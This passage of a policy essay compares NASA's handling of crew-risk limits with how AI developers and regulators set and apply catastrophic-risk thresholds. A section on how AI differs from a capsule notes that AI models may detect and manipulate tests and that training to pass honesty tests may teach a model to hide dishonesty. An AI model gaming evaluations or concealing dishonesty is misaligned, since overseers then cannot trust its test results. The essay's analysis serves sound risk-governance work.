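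Hill replied that such critics lacked information. His own team had needed weeks to understand the problem, even with help from NASA's engineers. In January 2026, two former astronauts who had objected met the team and the engineers, and afterward seemed to accept the decision. Stahl doesn't name them, so this account doesn't show whether Camarda had changed his mind. The meeting suggests that giving critics the data works better than telling them they haven't seen it.

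Wattles reported John Honeycutt as saying that managers paused at the end of the readiness review in March to let anyone dissent, and nobody did. The four astronauts listened from Houston, partly to hear how managers had judged the shield.

That silence is good evidence only if people with doubts would have spoken. Suppose three engineers in the meeting have serious doubts. If each has a 50% chance of raising them in front of senior managers, all three stay quiet about 12% of the time, and if each has a 20% chance, that rises to about half the time. By March 2026, anyone objecting to the shield would have been asking NASA to undo a plan it had followed for over a year, with the launch less than three weeks away.

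A technical authority could have refused to concur and sent the decision higher, the crew's representatives could have withheld consent, and the Administrator could have stopped the flight. Camarda could do none of these things because he had retired and the formal process is for members of NASA's team, so he had to rely on persuasion and the press.

The shield worked and lost much less charred material than on Artemis I, which strongly supports the engineers' account of what had gone wrong. The result doesn't resolve Camarda's complaint that NASA had left itself no good choice, because it had to either fly a flawed shield or accept another long delay.

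| Decision | Part played by an estimate | Who could have stopped it | Was the crew's risk stated in public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| STS-121, launch with the existing foam ramps | A "probable, catastrophic" rating, which the Administrator disputed | The Administrator, who heard the objections and went ahead | NASA published risk figures for the Shuttle in that era |
| Starliner, return without its crew | The 1 in 270 finding gave little help, and uncertainty about the thrusters decided it | NASA's leaders, who kept the crew off | NASA explained the uncertainty in words |
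| Artemis II, launch with the existing heat shield | NASA declined to give a figure | The Administrator, or a refusal by a technical authority or the crew's representatives, unless a higher official overruled it | In words only |

### Whether a signature makes anyone answerable

Critics can argue that having a named manager accept the risk turns a failure into paperwork, because a capsule that exceeds its limit for loss-of-crew risk becomes acceptable once the right people sign a form. NASA's risk procedures make the manager accountable but set no particular penalty for being wrong.

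Waiting for an accident to reveal bad judgment is too cruel, and it is also too slow because serious accidents are rare even on dangerous vehicles. Suppose an official accepts a risk they believe is 1 in 500 per flight when it is really 1 in 50. The next five flights have about a 90% chance of going well, and by then the official may have been promoted for keeping the program on schedule.

An official can be held to account only through what they wrote down at the time, and reviewers can check a number later but not a statement that everyone felt confident. For example, a manager might record that the risk is 1 in 200, that the limit is 1 in 270, and that the gap is tolerable because parachutes fail less than once in 2,000 landings. If later tests show that the parachute figure was wrong, someone can reopen the decision before the next launch.

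Commercial Crew never tested this, because NASA recorded no missed limit that would have needed someone's signature. GAO wanted agreement in advance on how to judge the crew's risk, which would have made it harder to avoid a signature by choosing a calculation that gave a lower risk.

The crew also need to know the loss-of-crew number. Reid Wiseman, who commanded Artemis II, said the heat shield would be safe if NASA kept to its new re-entry path, so he had clearly thought about the main danger. But an astronaut who hears only that managers feel confident is consenting on the strength of their judgment, without knowing the estimated risk. Wiseman's crewmate Christina Koch will soon take part in such conversations as an engineering official, because NASA (2026) has named her acting deputy chief engineer from November 1.

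Of the three decisions, the one to launch STS-121 had the clearest record of responsibility, because the public could see who had objected, what they wanted and who overruled them. NASA could create a similar record for every crewed flight by publishing the signed acceptance of the flight's largest risks before launch, with companies' trade secrets removed. Engineers outside the program could then check the assumptions after each flight. Knowing this, managers would have good reason to write down honest estimates, and to refuse to sign if the only argument for flying was that the launch date was close.

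## Whether AI risk limits should work as pass-fail gates or as targets

Like NASA, AI companies and the governments that regulate them have to decide what happens when a risk exceeds its limit. The risk they want to limit is that a new AI model contributes to a catastrophe, such as a biological attack. Published work on AI risk draws on NASA mostly for its accidents and the figure of 1 in 270.

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) uses the Challenger accident to show how schedule pressure can reverse the burden of proof. Engineers who wanted to delay the launch had to show that it was unsafe, when managers should have had to show that it was safe. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) also discusses Challenger, and argues that AI is enough like other technologies that its developers don't have to reinvent safety.

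Other writers use NASA's limit as a benchmark. *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), by a former ExxonMobil engineer, gives 1 in 270 as the highest risk NASA accepts for a single mission. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of superhuman AI. *We Know What It Looks Like When a Problem Is Being Treated*, an online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that NASA takes the limit seriously and that AI companies don't aim for anything nearly as strict.

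Both make NASA sound stricter than it is. NASA tolerates a risk of 1 in 30 for the first Moon landings, and its own advisers told it to consider accepting a shortfall in Commercial Crew. The contrast with AI is still large, though. The online companion quotes Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, as putting the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilization between 10 and 25 percent. This is a personal guess about the whole field, not a calculation for one product, but its low end is three times the risk NASA tolerates for a Moon landing, and it applies to everybody.

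*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto et al., 2025) adapts the kind of analysis that NASA and the nuclear industry use. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites NASA's 2014 paper on thresholds and goals as one precedent among several, and says no single approach fits every industry. But AI researchers have written little about how NASA responded when a design was forecast to miss its limit, so the lessons below from Commercial Crew and Constellation are inferences from NASA's record, not findings by AI researchers.

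### What the AI limits measure

In their 2024 paper *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung compared two kinds of limit for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones. A risk threshold sets how much risk is too much. A capability threshold describes an ability, such as helping a novice make a weapon, that makes a model too dangerous without further safeguards. They considered risk thresholds more principled but harder to evaluate reliably, so they recommended that companies use them to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions.

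The leading AI companies' published limits describe capabilities. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets one threshold at a model that can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons. Another threshold, for automated research, includes numbers, but they measure the cost of replacing the company's researchers and the speed of AI progress. OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" levels also describe capabilities. None of these levels is a probability of harm, so nobody can compare them directly with NASA's 1 in 270.

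*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) calls capabilities a source of risk and treats a capability score as one input to a risk model. Suppose one group every ten years seriously attempts a certain kind of attack. A model has a 1 in 100 chance of giving the group the help it lacks, and the attack then succeeds one time in 100. The risk is about 1 in 100,000 a year. A capability test helps estimate only the second of these three numbers. If ten times as many groups tried, the risk would be ten times as high with the same model.

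Some companies have hardly begun to state how much risk they will tolerate. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's framework 0% for stating a risk tolerance, even though the company already scored its risks and could have said which score was too high. It recommends stating a tolerance as a percentage chance of a given amount of harm.

### The case for a gate

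People who want a gate expect developers under competition to reinterpret any limit that leaves room for interpretation. If a company's model exceeds a soft limit while a rival is about to release something similar, the company has a strong incentive to decide that the estimate was too cautious or the limit too strict. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that this is already happening. In its account, society has never agreed how much AI risk to tolerate, so people who promote AI have been able to substitute arms-race reasoning for an agreed tolerance, and safety thresholds have fallen as a result. Four NASA offices planned to judge the same Commercial Crew requirement in four different ways, even though nobody was racing to put a rival product on the market.

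MIRI's engineer describes gates in oil refining, where a severe enough risk can shut down a whole plant. He says mature industries don't begin an operation unless they can guarantee its safety at the required level. He adds in a footnote that companies will usually try everything else first, including motivated reasoning, so companies resist these gates too.

He also cites the physicist Arthur Compton, who worked on the atomic bomb and decided he would quit if the chance of igniting the atmosphere was above 3 in a million. In a 2023 survey, the median AI expert put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. Even 5% is almost 17,000 times Compton's limit. The engineer concedes that the survey covers the whole field rather than one project, and that the comparison ignores the benefits of AI.

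Compton could enforce a very strict limit because the physicists understood the relevant laws well enough to do the calculation. Nobody can do an equivalent calculation for AI.

Supporters of a gate can reasonably reply that if the developer has to prove a model is safe, the gate doesn't need an accurate estimate, because a developer that can't produce one fails. *upper bounds on tolerable risk*, a forum post that collects limits from many industries, similarly puts caution ahead of well-calibrated estimates. But if developers had to prove safety, very few frontier models could be released. MIRI's engineer would welcome that for superhuman AI, while people who expect large benefits from the technology would not, so the disagreement over the gate is partly about whether to build the technology.

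Passing a gate can also mislead. Developers increasingly defend their decisions with safety cases, like those NASA asks its contractors for. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that safety cases can't rule out unknown risks and may create a false sense of safety, especially about rare, severe failures.

### The case for a target

Supporters of targets begin with the limits of current AI risk estimates. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a report on a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modeling and governance, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) explain that traditional risk assessment works when engineers can identify in advance how a system fails, which they can't do for a general-purpose model used in many settings. Experts don't yet agree on the best available method for assessing AI risk.

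Part of the reason, according to Touzet and colleagues, is that developers train a model on data instead of designing its internal logic piece by piece, so analysts have no complete blueprint from which to draw a fault tree.

Suppose the limit is 1 in 10,000 a year, and analysts are 90% sure that each of the three inputs in the earlier example is within a factor of ten of the truth. If the errors are independent and lognormal, the combined estimate could be off by a factor of about 54 in either direction.

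| Summary of the same estimate (illustrative) | Annual risk | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 1 in 100,000 | Yes |
| Mean | About 1 in 5,300 | No |
| 95th percentile | About 1 in 1,850 | No |

The model comfortably meets the limit on its median risk estimate but clearly exceeds it on the mean. NASA uses the mean, so its approach would block the release. A company that wanted to release the model would presumably quote the median, which it could do without changing any inputs. To be 90% sure of meeting the limit, the company would need a median of about 1 in 220,000.

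*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies to this kind of doubt by returning to Challenger. The engineers who opposed that launch had no large statistical trials either, and officials often have to rely on imprecise, disputed expert judgments because doing nothing is also a choice. That is a good reason to make estimates and take them seriously, but not to approve a model at 1 in 11,000 and reject one at 1 in 9,000.

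A target lets people use the risk estimate for setting priorities, which is what it does best. In Commercial Crew, the calculation led to spending on debris shields and parachutes before anyone had to decide whether a capsule passed. An AI risk model could similarly help a company decide whether to work next month on better misuse filters or on protecting the model from theft. The framework that Wisakanto and colleagues describe fits this use because, according to Jackson and colleagues, it gives broad bands of risk with written assumptions instead of a single probability.

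Both sides accept that the estimates are poor but disagree about who should bear the burden of that uncertainty. A strict gate makes the developer wait, whereas a target exposes the public to the extra risk while the developer works to reduce it.

Touzet and colleagues think regulators should combine pass-fail gates with targets. They studied nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and found that all five use firm guarantees against unacceptable events alongside probabilistic estimates of everything else. NASA does much the same with its failure tolerance rules and its loss-of-crew figures. This is harder for AI because engineers can check whether a capsule has a second computer, but they have few comparable guarantees for a model whose workings they don't understand.

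### What happens when a model reaches a limit today

The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest, on paper, to a pass-fail gate. The code is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under Commitment 4, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, companies specify criteria for acceptable risk, determine whether their model meets them, and decide on that basis whether to proceed.

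According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, these criteria must be measurable, based on capabilities and set before the decision, so that a company can't adjust its tolerance just before a release. A company is supposed to release a model only if all its systemic risks are acceptable, but the company chooses how much risk is acceptable. It's as if Boeing and SpaceX had each set their own loss-of-crew limit, which is what NASA's advisory panel feared in 2009. The code also asks for "state of the art" risk modeling without defining it, as Jackson and colleagues point out.

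Government agencies commonly decide what level of risk is acceptable in nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation, according to the think tank CFG. The European Commission may yet move toward doing the same for AI. Its powers to demand information, get access to models and recall them were due to begin on August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

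Anthropic used to have something like a gate. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep risks "below acceptable levels". In February, Anthropic (2026) replaced it with version 3.0, which dropped the implied promise to pause.

Anthropic's reason, repeated in version 3.4, is that the danger to society depends on every developer. If one pauses while the others continue, the least careful companies set the pace. Anthropic now presents its most demanding measures as recommendations for the whole industry and says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It keeps its existing protections, publishes reports on the overall risk from its models, and sets safety goals that it will grade in public. These goals are close to what this debate calls targets,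 and Anthropic says they are "not hard commitments".

Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that they disliked the change at first but came to view it more favorably. They note that a footnote in the old policy let Anthropic lower its protections if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones, and they had already thought a pause unlikely. They also report Anthropic's argument that the old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could trigger very burdensome measures or a pause.

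This is awkward for supporters of gates, because a company can weaken a hard limit by being slow to admit reaching it. But the change also supports their main prediction, because competition did lead a company to loosen its commitment. It also resembles the part of Constellation's move from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 270 that looked like a relaxation, because Anthropic points to the drawbacks of complying when other companies don't and doesn't show that the old limit overstated the danger. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will copy the weaker promise without the extra transparency.

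OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is the clearest recent case of a model reaching a company's top level. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* that it was the company's first model to reach the Critical level for cyber capabilities. Two days later, OpenAI began releasing Astra to a limited number of organizations, with wider access to follow. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities, and The Free Press Journal reported that the public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

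The Critical level therefore led to restrictions on who could do what, not to cancellation. NASA similarly treats inspections of a docked capsule as a way to make a design acceptable without changing it. Relying on restrictions is reasonable if they hold, but the decision then depends on how well the refusals and access controls work, which the capability level doesn't measure.

### How AI differs from a capsule

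NASA's experience transfers to AI only as far as the conditions are similar, and on most points they aren't.

| Condition | Crewed capsule | Frontier AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Failure data | Component tests and records of earlier vehicles | Plenty on minor failures, very little on catastrophic ones |
| Design | NASA certifies a particular design | Developers keep changing the model, its tools and its safeguards |
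| Mission | Up to 210 days, with a known crew and route | Open-ended use by anyone with access |
| Independent technical authority | Officials outside the program must concur | Mostly the company's own officers and reviewers it selects |
| Outside customer | NASA can refuse to fly its astronauts | No single buyer whose refusal would stop a release |
| People at risk | Informed volunteers | The public |

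AI has a partial advantage on only one condition, failure data. To show with 95% confidence that a filter misses fewer than one dangerous request in 10,000, a company needs about 30,000 tests without a miss. It can run that many software tests quickly, while Crew Dragon would need centuries to complete 808 safe flights. But the result holds only for requests like those in the test, and attackers look for requests that nobody tested. Anthropic says it can't make guarantees against attackers who keep adapting.

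Unlike a heat shield, an AI model may also behave differently because it is being tested. Anthropic expects that AI systems may become increasingly able to detect and manipulate tests. MIRI's engineer compares this with a hidden failure in a refinery, such as an emergency valve that sticks without anyone noticing. He warns that training a model to pass honesty tests may also train it to hide dishonesty. If it does, a long run of passed tests would be weaker evidence of safety for a model than for a valve.

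Jackson and colleagues want analysts to assess the whole system, including the tools and interfaces around the model, so changes to the design matter. If a company lets an approved model run programs on other computers, the old estimate no longer describes the system people are using. A numeric limit would have to specify which changes require a new estimate.

An AI risk limit would also need a unit, such as risk per release or risk per year. MIRI's engineer notes that risk assessors usually work with a fixed period such as a year. Suppose a regulator allows each new model a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, and five companies each release four models a year. If every model just meets that limit, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 2% a year and 18% over a decade. NASA's total risk also grows with each mission, but NASA controls how many missions it flies.

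Independent authority is the part of NASA's approach that AI companies could most easily copy. Anthropic has an officer responsible for the policy, an anonymous channel for staff, and an annual outside check on whether it has followed its main procedures. In April 2026, it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to request outside review of its risk reports and to approve the company's choice of reviewers. These are real checks, but Williams and Freund wrote of version 3.0 of the policy that the company still set its own goals, judged its own progress and decided what to redact, which they called "grading its own homework". The trust's new powers address only some of that criticism.

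NASA was also the customer in Commercial Crew, so Boeing and SpaceX had to take its limit seriously. An AI company has many customers, and one that worries about catastrophic risk can't affect a release by canceling its subscription. A regulator could take NASA's place, and might be freer to refuse approval, since NASA needed the spacecraft to staff the space station. But a government that fears falling behind another country in AI could feel just as dependent on the product.

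### Limits for people who have not volunteered

Risk limits are far stricter for the public than for astronauts because people who live under a spacecraft's path haven't chosen to take part in a flight they know is dangerous. In 2010 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses private launches and re-entries, limited debris casualties to an average of 0.00003 per mission with a re-entry vehicle, or one in about 33,000 missions. A capsule with a 1 in 270 chance of killing its crew of four averages about 0.015 deaths per flight, nearly 500 times as high.

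The FAA made an exception even to this limit. Its *Waiver of Acceptable Mission Risk Restriction for Reentry and a Reentry Vehicle* (2010) concerns a demonstration flight of SpaceX's Dragon, years before the capsule carried astronauts. SpaceX had calculated 21 expected casualties per million missions and believed it complied, but the FAA calculated more than twice that.

| Part of the mission | FAA estimate of casualties per million missions |
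|---|---|
| Launch | 19 |
| Planned re-entry | 7 |
| Failed attempt at re-entry | 21 |
| Total | 47 |
| Limit | 30 |

The law allowed a waiver only if it would not jeopardize public safety, property, national security or foreign policy, and would be in the public interest. On safety, the FAA reasoned that launch and re-entry were distinct enough to judge separately, because SpaceX would check Dragon's condition in orbit and could cancel the re-entry. Judged that way, the launch scored 19 and the re-entry 28, both under the limit of 30. The FAA also noted that Dragon carried more than four times the propellant it needed and two more parachutes than it needed for a gentle landing.

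Splitting the limit was generous, since two limits of 30 allow a total of 60, and it looks like the sort of reinterpretation that supporters of gates complain about. But the FAA had said in a 1999 notice, long before Dragon's application, that separate treatment might be appropriate in such cases. It published its figures and reasons in the Federal Register, under the name of the responsible official, so anyone who disagreed could see what to dispute.

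Limits that protect the public can therefore allow exceptions and still be meaningful, if a regulator makes the decision and explains it. But the precedent supports only small exceptions. Debris from Dragon could have hurt a few people at most. If the AI risk in the earlier example, 1 in 100,000 a year, were a risk of killing a million people, the average would be ten deaths a year, more than 300,000 times what the FAA allowed for a mission. A limit on AI risk has to specify the size of the harm as well as its probability, and the case for a waiver gets weaker as the harm becomes larger and less reversible.

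### What would make a target bind

The NASA and FAA cases suggest five conditions for a target that developers can't simply ignore. To illustrate them, suppose the target is a mean risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, and a company's model is the one from the earlier example, with a mean risk of about 1 in 5,300.

A named person first has to accept the shortfall. NASA's managers sign for risks to a crew whose representatives have consented, but an AI company's chief executive can't consent for the public. When the risk is to the public, the company's executive should sign the estimate, and then a government official should accept the shortfall, as one did for Dragon.

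The company would also publish the shortfall before release, along with the range and the main assumptions. Commercial Crew was less open than this, since the public record lacks the capsules' final estimates. As of December 2025, MIRI's engineer knew of no major AI company that had published a concrete estimate of the risk remaining after its safeguards. Some details, such as how to get around a filter, would have to stay secret. Jackson and colleagues suggest tiered disclosure, which would let reviewers see more than the public does.

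A target needs a deadline, and NASA's duty to keep improving its vehicles has none. The AI company might get six months to bring the mean below 1 in 10,000. If it failed, it would have to restrict access to a smaller group of vetted users. This works only if the company can still withdraw access, which it can't do once it has published the model's weights, the numbers anyone needs to run a copy. A model released that way should meet the target on the day of release.

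Independent reviewers should agree on the method before anyone knows the result. In the example, the choice between the median and the mean decides whether the model passes, so the company shouldn't make that choice. Reviewers should also produce their own estimate, because the FAA found Dragon's shortfall only by redoing the calculation.

Finally, there has to be an outer limit, say 1 in 1,000 a year, that no official can waive. The developer should have to show with 95% confidence that a model's risk is below this limit, because the estimates are so uncertain that regulators could hardly ever prove it was above. The example model passes, since its 95th percentile is about 1 in 1,850, and the company could release it under the other four conditions. If each input could be wrong by a factor of 20 instead of ten, the 95th percentile would be about 1 in 560 and the model would fail, although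 its median would still be 1 in 100,000. The company would then have to learn more about the risk or add safeguards before releasing the model.

For some dangers, nobody will be able to defend even a range that wide, so the outer limit could be a capability threshold with required safeguards. For example, a developer could be barred from releasing a model that can help novices make biological weapons until outside testers have tried and failed to get past its protections. This would follow Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung's advice, and it resembles NASA's rule that a spacecraft must survive one failure whatever the calculated risk.

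An outer limit that each company set for itself would have the same weakness as Anthropic's old promise to pause. Anthropic says the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. If the same limit applied to every developer, a company that stopped at it would lose much less ground to its rivals.
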